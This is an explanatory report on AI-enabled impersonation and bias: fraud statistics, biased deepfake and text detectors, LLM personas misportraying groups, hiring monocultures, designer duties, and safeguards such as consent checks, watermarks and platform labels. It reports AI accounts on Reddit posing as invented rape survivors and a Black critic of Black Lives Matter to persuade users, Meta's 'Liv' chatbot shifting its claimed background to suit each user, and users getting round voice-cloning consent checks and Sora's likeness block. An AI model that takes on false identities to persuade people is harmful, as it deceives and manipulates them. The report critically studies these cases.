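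| Tech and customer support fraud | 45% | 49% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 44% | 63% |
| Government impersonation | 27% | 52% |

The last three rows cover all complaints about crimes in which someone usually poses as a technician, a lover or an official, and the great majority of these complaints have no AI tag. Older people are heavily over-represented in these rows, but not in the AI-tagged complaints. The figures therefore provide no evidence that AI has made fraud fall more disproportionately on older people, who were already losing a great deal to impostors.

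Older people who reported an AI-related crime lost about $112,000 on average, four times the average for everyone else. Much of this gap probably exists because older people have more savings. Even a criminal who picked victims at random would take more from wealthier people, so large losses are weak evidence that criminals target older people.

The comparison is incomplete because about a fifth of all complaints give no age. Older victims may also be less likely to suspect AI or to mention it, which would lower their share of the tagged complaints. AARP's *New FBI Report* cites figures from the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, that show a similar pattern. People aged 50 and over reported losing $4.3 billion to fraud in 2025, and younger adults $2.3 billion. But these losses are less than half of the $15.9 billion the agency recorded, so the victims' ages are unknown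 for most of the money lost.

### Defences that fail some groups more often

A detector or identity check can miss fakes that copy members of a group, which leaves them less protected. It can also reject the group's genuine members, which locks them out of accounts or discredits real recordings of them. An average can hide either problem. Suppose that a bank's voice check wrongly rejects 5% of genuine customers, and that a tenth of the customers have an accent that the software handles badly. The rate could be 4% for most customers and 14% for that tenth:

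0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 14% = 5%

The smaller group would then suffer 28% of the wrongful rejections.

In *An Examination of Fairness of AI Models for Deepfake Detection*, Trinh and Liu (2021) tested three deepfake video detectors on faces from different races and both sexes, and found that error rates differed by up to 10.7 percentage points between groups. Most of the people in a standard training dataset were white. Many of its fakes put one person's face on someone of another race or sex, so a detector could learn to associate certain faces with fakery.

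Remote identity checks usually compare a selfie with the photograph on an identity document, and their error rates for different demographic groups vary by product. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification technologies across demographics* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five commercial products on 3,991 people. Two showed no significant differences between groups, although one of them still rejected about 10.5% of genuine users. Another product rejected Black people and people with darker skin more often than others.

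Tools that analyse voices and writing have the same problem. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (Hutiri and Ding, 2022) found that speaker-recognition software worked less well for women and for people from outside the United States. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors of AI-written text on 91 essays that people had written for an English proficiency test. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they rarely made that mistake with essays by American schoolchildren. The detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary. All four studies predate the newest fakes and detectors, so they show that such gaps occur but not how large they are today.

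Some people cannot complete an identity check. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, Oommen and Sharma (2026) interviewed 16 blind and low-vision people about checks for American government services and analysed 219 Reddit posts. Their tally of problems covers only 13 interviewees, all of whom had trouble logging in. One person lost access to a benefits account because the software rejected every photograph of an identity card and gave no explanation that a screen reader could read.

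Face liveness checks are meant to confirm that a living person is in front of the camera, rather than a photograph or a deepfake. They typically ask users to line up their faces with something on the screen, which made the check run by ID.me, a company that verifies identities for government agencies, hard for one interviewee to use. The interviewee found Apple's Face ID much easier because it guides the user with sound and vibration. Both systems examine faces, so the barrier was the instructions rather than face recognition itself.

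An identity check designed to stop impostors can make blind people easier to impersonate, because those who cannot pass it alone use workarounds that can expose them to fraud. Interviewees described giving their details to sighted helpers and saying their Social Security numbers aloud in a public office. Several relied on the telephone, where voice cloning is a particular danger. The interviews show how this happens, but there were too few to show how often.

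### When an AI speaks for a group

Some researchers and companies use language models in place of survey respondents, telling a model to answer as, say, a Black woman or a person with impaired vision. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested this practice on four models from 2023, comparing the models' answers for 16 identities with those of 3,200 people in the United States. Some of these people answered as themselves, while others imitated a group they did not belong to.

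The models' answers were often closer to outsiders' imitations of a group than to what its members said. Wang and colleagues made 24 comparisons for each identity on the question of what it is like to belong to that group, using six measures on each model. The persona was significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 23 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When asked about immigration, for example, GPT-4's answers as a visually impaired person focused on being unable to see the crowds at the border. A likely reason is that text on the web rarely states its author's group, and when the words "a blind person" do appear, the writer may well be sighted.

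The answers also varied too little. In 100 attempts at a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible positions, and on nearly every measure real members of the group disagreed with each other more than the simulated ones did. Like other models that favour the likeliest answer, they amplified what was already common, in this case making a group's most common opinion appear more often than it did in its members' real answers.

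Simple remedies helped only partly. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, turned GPT-4's answers into nonsense before they became as varied as people's. Giving the persona a name such as "Darnell Pierre", instead of calling it a Black man, usually brought the answers closer to those of real Black respondents.

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, devised a way to measure caricature. They had GPT-4 write three sets of forum comments:

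1. comments by a persona on a topic, such as a non-binary person on computers
2. comments by "a person" on the same topic
3. comments by the persona with no topic given

They first checked whether software could tell the first set from the second. If it can't, the persona has changed nothing and there is no caricature. They then measured how far each set leaned towards words typical of the persona and away from words typical of the topic. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ are the results for the three sets, then

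exaggeration = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / (*s*₃ − *s*₂)

A score of 0 means the persona's comments are as focused on the topic as anyone's. A score of 1 means they reflect the persona's identity as strongly as they would if no topic were given. With values of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, the score is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5.

Among 15 personas, the non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative ones had the highest caricature scores in the forum test. Broad topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones. But a low score doesn't rule out stereotyping. The "woman" persona scored low, yet when GPT-4 was given no topic, it wrote in that persona about being pleased with a new vacuum cleaner. The method compares GPT-4's persona responses with its own default output, so it measures exaggeration relative to that default rather than how much the responses differ from those of real people.

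Both studies used models that are now old, so they don't show whether current systems have the same problems. Wang and colleagues expect the problems to last as long as models learn mainly to predict ordinary web text, which is a reasonable forecast.

### Invented members of real groups

An experiment on Reddit showed how a false identity can make an argument more credible. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a forum where people post their opinions and invite others to change them. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. In some, the AI claimed to be a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For part of the experiment, another model guessed each user's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts so that the accounts could tailor their replies.

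The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. The university's ethics commission had issued a warning to the lead researcher, Reddit threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish. A draft reported that the AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones. That figure may be unreliable because the paper was never published and the human comments were not a randomly assigned comparison group.

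The false identities did harm whether or not they persuaded anyone. A reader who sees a comment from a Black man criticising Black Lives Matter may take it as evidence of what some Black people think, but this man was invented. Nobody has published caricature scores for these comments, but a plausible persona may misrepresent a group more effectively than a crude stereotype.

In 2023 Meta created an Instagram profile for "Liv", one of a set of openly artificial characters. Its biography described a "Proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller". When Karen Attiah, a Washington Post columnist, questioned the chatbot behind the profile in January 2025, it answered that its creators included no Black people. It also described an African American upbringing to Attiah but told another user that its family was Italian American. Meta soon deleted the profile and others like it, saying a bug had prevented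 people from blocking them.

Liv's account of its creators is poor evidence about Meta's staff because a chatbot can invent such details. Its changing family history is more informative because it suggests that the model was adjusting its claimed identity to suit its audience. The label "AI" kept users from mistaking Liv for a real woman but did not make the portrayal of Black queer mothers more accurate.

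### When simulated respondents are defensible

Models have reproduced the results of many surveys and experiments with real people, as supporters of simulated respondents point out, but mostly for averages and multiple-choice answers. A model can get these right overall while missing the disagreement within a group. Cheng and colleagues add that a model may have memorised a published result from its training data, in which case matching it shows little about how the model would do on a new question.

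Wang and colleagues consider the practice easier to justify for pilot studies that precede work with real participants, for research that would otherwise cost too much, and for material that would distress people. Their tests found almost no misportrayal when models judged whether a message was offensive, but a good deal when models described life as a member of a group. Using models for such descriptions is also harder to defend in principle, because only members can supply that knowledge.

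A designer who only wants a wide range of reactions to a new product may not need demographic personas. In the same study, random personas built from details such as pets and favourite meals produced at least as much variety in three of the four models as personas based on race, sex, age or disability.

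## What do designers and deployers owe the people affected?

Anyone who makes or uses a realistic copy of a person should normally have that person's permission, even if the copy fools nobody. Anyone who builds or uses a system that depicts or judges people should test it for bias and fix the errors they find. Philosophers disagree about the reasons for these duties, and the reasons matter in hard cases such as satire and copies of dead people's voices. Blame for a harm should depend on who could have foreseen and prevented it, and often both the designer and the deployer could have.

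### Why a copy can wrong someone without fooling anyone

The simplest objection to deepfakes is that they are dishonest. This explains what is wrong with fraud, but not what was wrong with Grok's bikini pictures, which didn't have to fool anyone. *How to Be Dishonest with Deepfakes* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, defines dishonesty as intentionally distorting the facts as one understands them. By that definition, if Doug fakes a recording of Ethel laughing at racist jokes, he is dishonest, but Hank, who shares the recording without knowing that it is fake, is not.

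*The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (De Ruiter, 2021) puts more weight on whether the person shown would object. The argument starts from Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means to our own ends. De Ruiter adds that other people know us by our face and voice, so a realistic fake interferes with our identity. Deception and the maker's intent also matter, and a fake can be wrong because of its maker's intent even if the person shown consents and nobody is deceived. For example, an extremist politician might consent to a clearly labelled fake of himself insulting a minority, hoping to stir up tension and win votes while denying responsibility.

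Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, argues that a deepfake can wrong someone even if nobody ever finds out. He compares a man who makes a sexual deepfake of a woman, using software that guarantees permanent secrecy, to a creditor who steals a chequebook and forges a cheque for exactly the £50 he is owed. Only the account holder had the authority to sign the cheque, and likewise only the woman has the authority to let someone generate new performances from her face. Labelling the deepfake does not excuse making it without her permission, just as admitting to a forgery does not excuse the forgery.

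Kirkpatrick accepts that some people will not share this intuition about secret deepfakes. The disagreement matters less in practice than it seems. No phone or website can guarantee that a picture stays secret, so even someone who cares only about harm has a reason to condemn apps that make sexual deepfakes.

A fake can also do harm when nobody believes it. Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, call sexual deepfakes "virtual domination", which turns real people into digital toys. They also describe the harm of having to respond to a fake. According to a political legend, Lyndon Johnson once wanted to spread a rumour that an opponent had sex with pigs, just to make him deny it. A deepfake would put far more pressure on the opponent to speak, and the denial would humiliate him even if everyone accepted it. Rini and Cohen concede that rumours and forged letters can do the same harm,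 but deepfakes make it easy for a jealous colleague or a bored teenager to inflict.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett worried more about the public than about the person copied. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2023), he wanted to hold companies liable for generating fake people. In passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he called for a ban on making counterfeit people and passing them on, because even fakes that people can expose would damage trust. His argument also applies when a fake person is not a copy of anyone and there is nobody to ask for consent, as with the Black man whom an AI invented to criticise Black Lives Matter on Reddit.

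Dennett probably exaggerated when he called counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". *Conceptual and moral ambiguities of deepfakes* argues that photographic trickery is old, and that people can go back to being sceptical of all images. *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* (Sorell, 2022) calls deepfakes' power to do major political harm "highly conditional" in countries with sophisticated mass media. But scepticism also does harm, because people who are looking for fakes also reject genuine recordings.

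### Satire, dead relatives and lost speech

These accounts agree about fraud but not about satire. In 2018 a Flemish socialist party released a deepfake of Donald Trump urging Belgium to leave the Paris climate agreement. The fake Trump said at the end that the video was fake, though Rini and Cohen note that some commenters apparently missed this. The party doesn't seem to have been dishonest, but Trump would probably have objected. Kirkpatrick would allow a cartoon of Trump, because a cartoon is the artist's own interpretation, but would not allow software to generate a performance from his face.

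Kirkpatrick's distinction protects most satire but is too strict as an absolute rule. A skilled human impressionist could give the same performance without breaking the rule. The public's interest in mocking politicians seems strong enough to justify a clearly labelled political joke, but it does not justify a sexual deepfake of a politician.

Imitating a dead relative's voice raises the problem of consent even when nobody is deceived, as when a family uses a grandmother's voice to read bedtime stories. She may have left instructions, as the actor Robin Williams did when he used his will to forbid commercial use of his voice and image for 25 years after his death. If she didn't, De Ruiter would ask her next of kin, who probably know best what she would have wanted. But relatives may disagree or want to make money, so permission given in life is much better evidence of her wishes. A dead person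 also can't deny having said the words, the way the Baltimore principal did.

There is some evidence that a company may not easily win people's trust by using a familiar voice. In one experiment in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, 65 people rated an online creator they followed and then an animated character. Giving the character the creator's cloned voice did not bring its ratings for trust, likability or competence significantly closer to the creator's. However, the character's stiff face distracted many participants, and a grieving person might respond very differently to a parent's voice.

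All these accounts support cloning the voice of someone who is losing their speech to a disease such as ALS, which gradually paralyses the muscles. The speaker consents, friends know about the clone, and strangers hear words that the speaker chose. The designer still has duties to the speaker. *When voices can be cloned* (Niu, Qi and Li, 2026) cites research in which people who speak through devices judged AI voices partly by whether they reflected their culture and sense of self. A clone that flattens someone's accent would fail that test. If the software also composed the sentences, listeners could no longer assume that the speaker had chosen the words.

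Singers could lose both identity and income to voice cloning. Niu and colleagues reviewed the research and found no study of how singers react to it, so the closest evidence is about AI music in general. In a survey of more than 2,630 members of PRS for Music, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers, 79% worried about competition from AI-generated music and 76% thought AI could harm creators' livelihoods. In a 2025 survey by the trade body UK Music, 66% of creators said AI threatened their careers.

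These surveys measure worry rather than losses. AI can also help musicians. In an experiment with 40 violin students, those who practised with AI applications ended up much more confident in their playing. Niu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether AI replaces a performer or supports work that the performer controls. Lack of consent explains the complaint about replacement better than deception does, because a clone labelled "AI" can take work from a singer without fooling any listeners.

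### Should AI mirror the world or correct it?

A designer deciding how often an image generator should show engineers as women could aim for women's share of engineers in the training pictures, their share of engineers in the workforce, or half.

The best argument for mirroring the data is that designers don't have to decide what society should look like, and anyone with access to the data can check the result. Mirroring is clearly the right aim for a historian who uses a model to study how newspapers described nurses in 1950, because any correction would falsify the record. But most training data is whatever was easy to collect, so there is no particular reason to treat it as an accurate picture of society.

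A system that reflects real differences between groups has the advantage of accuracy. If a disease is more common in one group, a doctor who ignores this will miss cases in that group. The difficulty is choosing which facts the system should reflect. The American hospital software that ranked patients by expected cost reflected past spending well, but ranking them by illness would have been fairer to Black patients.

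Those who want AI to correct for injustice argue that past discrimination shaped both the data and the world, so a designer who copies either one helps to preserve the effects of that discrimination. For example, people who saw AI pictures of white male managers became more likely to pick white men as managers. The main objection is that nobody elected designers to decide what justice requires. Their corrections can also create falsehoods. Google's Gemini, for instance, drew German soldiers of the Second World War as Black and Asian. Formal rules do not remove the need for judgement. Stanford Law School's *Rethinking Algorithmic Decision-Making* describes research showing that algorithms designed to be "fair" don't always produce equitable or desirable outcomes.

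The right aim depends on what the system is for. Factual answers should mirror the world, and decisions about people should depend on relevant factors, such as illness or skill. The right aim for generated images is less clear, because someone who asks for "an engineer" hasn't said whether they want a typical one. But none of these aims justifies a system that makes a gap wider than it is in both the data and the world. Designers can therefore accept a duty not to amplify bias even if they still disagree about the right aim.

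### When many employers share one system

Suppose a hiring system rejects graduates of one college for no good reason. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that a single employer who used it would be foolish but would not wrong those graduates, because employers don't owe applicants an efficient search for staff. If most employers used it, the same people would lose nearly every opportunity, and an arbitrary rule can't justify so much harm. This harm could occur even if the system treated racial groups equally.

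Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that were supposed to measure traits such as risk-taking, and the vendor's models advised against 41.8% of applications on average. If ten models made independent decisions at that rate, the chance that all ten would advise against the same person would be

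0.418¹⁰ ≈ 0.00016

or about 1 in 6,000. Among people who applied for ten positions, the actual figure was 4%, or 1 in 25.

This calculation is rough, because rejection rates varied between jobs and some people may have applied only for jobs that didn't suit them. But the researchers also found more universal rejection than expected by chance. When they simulated everyone applying for every position, each applicant got a recommendation from at least one model. Pymetrics also reused people's game results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could count against someone for that long.

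Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that sharing a system doesn't reduce the number of jobs. If two firms each hire one of three candidates, one candidate goes without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. If the rankings are random, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of missing out in either case. A shared system may also be easier to check for discrimination. Hedden and Raghavan accept, though, that several different algorithms can provide information that a single one misses.

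The argument is right about the number of jobs, but its example covers only one round of hiring. If the firms used the same shared ranking three times, the same candidate would miss out every time. If they drew a new random ranking for each decision, the chance of one candidate missing out all three times would be only 1 in 9. A long spell of unemployment usually does more damage than a short one, so concentrating rejections on the same people is worse even if the total stays the same.

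### Who is to blame?

De Ruiter calls deepfake technology morally suspect but not wrong in itself, whereas designers sometimes argue that their tools are neutral and that only users are to blame. De Ruiter agrees that a capacity for harm doesn't make a technology wrong, since people can do great harm with a chainsaw. But a chainsaw's main purpose is innocent, while the main purpose of deepfake software is to make footage that isn't genuine.

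A designer's share of the blame should depend on how predictable the misuse was and how easily the designer could have prevented it. An app that makes fake nudes from ordinary photographs has almost no innocent use, so its designer shares the blame for nearly every picture. The designer of a general voice cloner is partly to blame for fraud if anyone can clone a stranger's voice without any check, but isn't responsible for every fraud committed with it. Dennett wanted to make companies liable for any misuse of their products, which would treat careful and careless designers alike and might drive useful voice tools off the market.

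Designers are responsible for harm that reasonable testing would have revealed, even if nobody misused the system. Pymetrics' hiring models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants overall, a ratio of 0.90. That passes a common American test, which flags ratios below 0.8. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, they found that 10.6% of positions with enough data failed the test for Black applicants. Those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model, but its published analysis gave only overall results, which hid these failures.

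A deployer shares the duty when it makes choices the designer can't make for it. Each employer chose at least 50 current employees as examples for its model to learn from, decided whether pymetrics could ask applicants about race and sex, and decided what to do with the recommendations. An employer that picked examples mostly from one group could have introduced bias, and one that refused to collect demographic data made such bias very hard to find.

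Publishing a model for anyone to run and modify has real benefits. Researchers could test Parler-TTS and Stable Diffusion so thoroughly because both are public, and someone losing their speech can run an open model at home without giving a company recordings of their voice. But a designer can't recall a published model or stop people from removing its safeguards, so more of the testing has to happen before release. These benefits are a good reason to publish a general speech model, but a very weak reason to publish a model built to copy one actress's face.

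Harm often involves many people, and one person's blame doesn't shrink because others share it. Hank did not act dishonestly when he shared the recording of Ethel, but once he learns it is fake, he should take it down and tell the people he sent it to. In hiring, each employer sees only its own decisions, so the vendor has a duty to check whether its models are rejecting the same people everywhere. If nobody could have foreseen a harm, nobody deserves blame for it, but the company that profited from the system should still help repair the damage.

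### Duties that outsiders can check

Designers and deployers need to keep evidence that they have met each duty, because no one can check a promise to be "responsible". Consent protects the person copied and disclosure through a label protects the audience, so meeting one duty doesn't satisfy the other.

| Duty | Designer | Deployer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Require proof of permission before copying a real person | Agree the purpose, payment and end date with that person | A dated permission for each copy |
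| Testing | Measure results by group for each use, not just overall | Repeat the test on its own applicants or customers | Published results with a stated baseline |
| Disclosure | Mark generated media and state known weaknesses | Tell people when AI is speaking to them or judging them | The wording and timing of the notice |
| Redress | Remove unauthorised copies and fix faults for every customer | Offer a review by someone who has not seen the AI's advice | The number of complaints, their outcomes and the time taken |

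Satire of public figures needs an exception to the consent rule, but not to the disclosure rule. Redress matters most when many deployers share a system. If an applicant proves to one employer that a score was wrong, the designer should correct it for every other employer that uses the system, so that the applicant doesn't have to prove it again to each one.

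## Which safeguards work against impersonation?

The safeguard most likely to defeat an impersonation scam is a check through a second channel, such as calling the supposed caller on a number the victim already has. This works no matter how convincing the fake is. Safeguards at earlier stages are less reliable. Some voice-cloning products will copy a stranger's voice for anyone who ticks a box, and social networks fail to label much of the AI content people post, even when the file is marked as AI-generated.

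### Consent before cloning

A voice-cloning company can prevent a fake from being made, because the customer has to supply a recording first. The nonprofit Consumer Reports tested six companies' safeguards by trying to clone a colleague's voice from publicly available audio, using free or cheap products. Brookman (2025), in *Statement of Justin Brookman*, told a United States Senate subcommittee that four of the six products made the clone easily. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked only for a ticked box or a similar promise that the researchers had the right to use the voice.

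The other two companies, Descript and Resemble AI, asked the customer to speak a specific phrase. According to NBC Miami, the researchers easily got past Resemble AI's check with existing audio, so only Descript's was somewhat effective. But a fraudster could make a clone with another product and have it read Descript's consent statement, so one company's consent check is only as effective as its competitors' checks.

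A voice-cloning company needs at least two comparisons to check consent properly. It asks the speaker to read a new sentence each time, then confirms that the speaker read that sentence and that the voice matches the recording to be cloned. An old recording fails the first comparison, and a different person reading the sentence fails the second. A cloned voice could still pass both, so the company also needs a way to detect synthetic speech.

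Speechify seems to have added part of such a check without the comparisons. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, asked federal and state authorities to investigate the company. The group's *Draft Complaint* (2026) alleges that Speechify displays a script but never confirms that the customer has read it, and that customers can avoid the script altogether. The group reports that it cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure, and that it also made a clone of Joe Biden's voice deliver the message from the 2024 New Hampshire call. These are one side's allegations, but a regulator could quickly repeat the tests.

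Some companies also refuse to clone particular people. ElevenLabs told Axios that it blocks clones of celebrities and public figures and uses both software and human reviewers to find violations (*Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers*, 2026). Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it’s me* describes one such block as covering hundreds of public figures. A block like this might have stopped the fake Biden call, but it would not have protected the Baltimore principal or Deborah Del Mastro's daughter, who are not famous enough to be on such a list. Extending the list to everybody would require a database of everybody's voice, which would be a target for thieves.

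Outsiders can't yet tell how often these blocks work. In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan asked ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and VEED how many users they had flagged for breaking their rules, and what share they had caught before a clone existed. The second figure matters more, because catching users after they have made a clone doesn't prevent the fake.

Identifying customers could deter some of them from misusing the software. Four of the six products in the 2025 test required only a name, an email address or both. Consumer Reports wants companies to collect credit card details as well, so investigators can trace a fraudulent recording to an account. It also wants the software to refuse phrases common in scams. A determined criminal can use a stolen card and reword the script, but both measures would make casual misuse harder.

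Safeguards such as consent checks don't affect someone who runs an open speech model at home, because no company sees the request. Sharma and colleagues name several free tools of this kind. Consent checks are therefore more likely to stop a colleague with a grudge than an organised gang.

### Preset voices and control over one's likeness

A designer can avoid the problem of consent by not letting users supply a voice. When OpenAI launched a spoken version of ChatGPT in 2024, it allowed only preset voices made with voice actors. But in testing, the underlying model, GPT-4o, had occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes two remedies. The company trained the model on examples in the correct voice, and it added a separate classifier that compares the model's speech with the chosen preset in real time. If the voices don't match,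 the system cuts off the output.

In OpenAI's tests, the classifier had a recall of 1.0, meaning it caught every meaningful departure from the preset voice. Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so 4 or 5 of every 100 alarms were false. A larger share of alarms would probably be false in daily use, where real departures are rare. This is tolerable because a false alarm only ends a conversation. The perfect recall deserves more caution, since OpenAI ran the test itself and didn't publish how many clips it used.

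Still, this classifier should do better than a general deepfake detector because it only has to check whether a recording matches a known voice, while a general detector has to decide whether an unfamiliar voice belongs to a real person. But the safeguard covers only one product, so it does nothing about clones made elsewhere.

Sora, OpenAI's video generator, needed a different approach because many users wanted to appear in their own videos. When it launched in September 2025, OpenAI restricted uploads of all videos and of photographs showing realistic people, according to the *Sora 2 System Card*. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* describes a feature called "characters" that let people record their own face and voice, choose who could use them, and withdraw access at any time. Sora was supposed to block depictions of public figures who had not opted in.

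The block failed during the invitation-only launch. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reports that users generated footage of the actor Bryan Cranston despite the opt-in rule. Cranston complained to his union, and OpenAI agreed to work with the union and talent agencies on stronger guardrails, a response few private individuals could have got.

OpenAI later loosened another limit. By March 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Sora strengthens AI video safety through consent and traceability controls*, users could make videos from photographs of real people if they confirmed they had permission. On its own, this confirmation relies on the user's word, as the voice cloners' tick box does. The "characters" feature was better because the person shown gave the permission, though they could not recall videos that others had already downloaded by withdrawing it.

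OpenAI closed Sora in April 2026. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* describes the closure as part of cutting projects that used a lot of computing power, and reports that xAI and Google continued with video. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 reportedly blocks deepfakes of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt, after an earlier version angered American film studios. This is weak evidence because the report, PlayGround.ru's *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта*, comes from a games site. It is also another case involving stars whose studios can threaten to sue.

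### Marks inside the file and records attached to it

If a generator does make a fake, it can mark the file so that other software recognises it later. In a simple watermark for images, the designer keeps a secret pattern *w* with equal numbers of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel. The generator adds a small multiple α of the pattern to the brightness *x* of each pixel:

*x*′ = *x* + α*w*

To look for the watermark, a detector multiplies each pixel's brightness by the matching value of *w* and averages the results over the picture:

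score = average of *x*′*w* = (average of *xw*) + α

The score is close to α in a marked picture and close to 0 in an unmarked one, where the positive and negative products nearly cancel. If a picture has a million pixels whose brightness has a standard deviation of 50 levels, chance typically moves the score by 50/√1,000,000 = 0.05. Changing each pixel by one level, which nobody would notice, gives a score of about 1, which is 20 times as large.

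Because the score averages so many pixels, the watermark can survive some damage. But strong compression removes faint detail, including the pattern, and cropping or resizing shifts the pixels so they no longer line up with *w*. Many newer systems train neural networks to add and read marks that withstand such changes better.

Finding a watermark in a file is good evidence that the file came from a generator that uses that watermark. It doesn't identify the person who made the file or show that they meant to deceive anyone. A missing watermark proves very little, since the file may come from a generator that doesn't add one.

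A signed provenance record carries more information. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Google, Meta, OpenAI, Sony and the Associated Press. A Washington Post article reproduced in the AI Incident Database explains that these records, called Content Credentials, can name the camera that took a picture, the software that edited it or the AI system that generated it. In outline, signing works like this:

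1. The camera or software writes down what it did.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. It signs the hash and the history with a private key that only its owner holds.
4. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature with a matching public key.

If both checks succeed, the holder of the key vouched for that history and nobody has changed the file since. Anyone can still remove the record, although nobody can secretly rewrite it, so the Post's description of the data as "tamperproof" is too strong. A picture with a valid signature can also be false, because a camera can sign a genuine photograph of a screen that is showing a deepfake.

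Records can also be lost by accident. A social network usually makes a smaller copy of an uploaded picture and may not carry the record over. A screenshot creates a new file with no record. Even if the platform kept the old record, the hash would not match the new copy, so the platform would have to sign a new record. Watermarks are more likely to survive copying because they are part of the picture, which is a good reason to use both methods. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* describes a third method, an internal search tool that matches a video against Sora's past output and so needs no mark in the file.

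People can also remove or imitate marks deliberately, and The Verge called the visible ones on Sora's videos "laughably easy to remove".

Ordinary users may struggle to check even an intact mark. In August 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, looked for detectors from 13 companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one of them. Marks help even less on a phone call, because a parent listening to a sobbing voice has no file to inspect and the phone displays no label.

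### How often platforms label AI posts

Social networks could check the marks for their users and display a label. In 2025, the Post tested whether they do this, using a video made in Sora. *Platform Transparency Falters* reports that only one of eight platforms, YouTube, disclosed that the video was AI-generated, and that YouTube's notice was hard to find.

In a larger test, published in October 2025, Indicator posted 516 AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 (33%). Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and the only videos TikTok labelled were those made with its own tool. Pinterest did best on images, correctly labelling 55%.

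The results were better in March 2026, when Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The table gives the shares Indicator reported in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*.

| Platform | AI posts labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about 33% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

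Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit. Whether a post got a label depended on the generator, the platform and the device used for the upload. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explains one cause in *AI disclosure on social media*. Meta's generator writes its AI notice in a different metadata field from the one OpenAI and Google use. Instagram recognised some of Meta's images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not check that field.

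Posts by the public are labeled no more reliably. AI Forensics examined search results and found labels on about half of the TikTok posts that contained AI images. On Instagram, it found labels on three of 13 such posts (23%), a small sample.

Indicator's tests were also fairly easy. It used well-known generators from companies that had promised to help with labelling, and it did not try to hide where its files came from. Someone who wants to deceive can choose a generator that adds no mark. The platform must then rely on detectors, which do badly on material from outside the laboratory. Legal duties such as the EU's may raise the rates for cooperative companies, but they will do less about people who avoid those companies.

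### What labels do to belief

A label helps only if people notice it and change their minds, and even then it does not undo the harm of a sexual deepfake. The Dais' *Human or AI*, a Canadian study, found that small labels had no meaningful effect on whether people trusted or shared AI content. Only a full-screen label, which covered the content until the viewer dismissed it, significantly reduced exposure. No social network uses one, and platforms have a reason not to, because interrupting people drives them away.

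Labels could also make unlabelled fakes more believable, a risk that researchers who study warnings on false news call the implied truth effect. Some extra trust would be reasonable. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 posts are AI-generated and that a platform labels 67 of those and none of the real ones. Of the 933 posts without a label, 33 are AI-generated:

33 / 933 ≈ 3.5%

That is well below the original 10%. If the platform labels only 14 of the 100, as Instagram's rate implies, 86 of the 986 unlabelled posts are AI-generated, or 8.7%. A missing label is then only weak evidence that a post is authentic. It is even weaker for deliberate fakes, which are more likely to be unlabelled because people who set out to deceive have the most reason to avoid marks.

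### Checking the request instead of the voice

The remaining safeguards do not depend on how convincing the fake is. Someone who hangs up and calls a relative's usual number will reach the real relative, even if the scammer's voice clone is perfect. To defeat this check, the scammer would also have to take over the relative's phone. Del Mastro learned the truth this way, but only after she had paid.

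Consumer Reports collected stories from its members that show other versions of the same check. A mother in Minnesota heard what sounded like her daughter crying, then looked at a location-sharing app and saw that her daughter was at home. A grandfather was about to send money when he reasoned that his grandchild's mother would have told him about any real emergency. A New York woman heard a voice that exactly matched her grandson's, but knew at once that it wasn't him because the caller used the wrong name for her.

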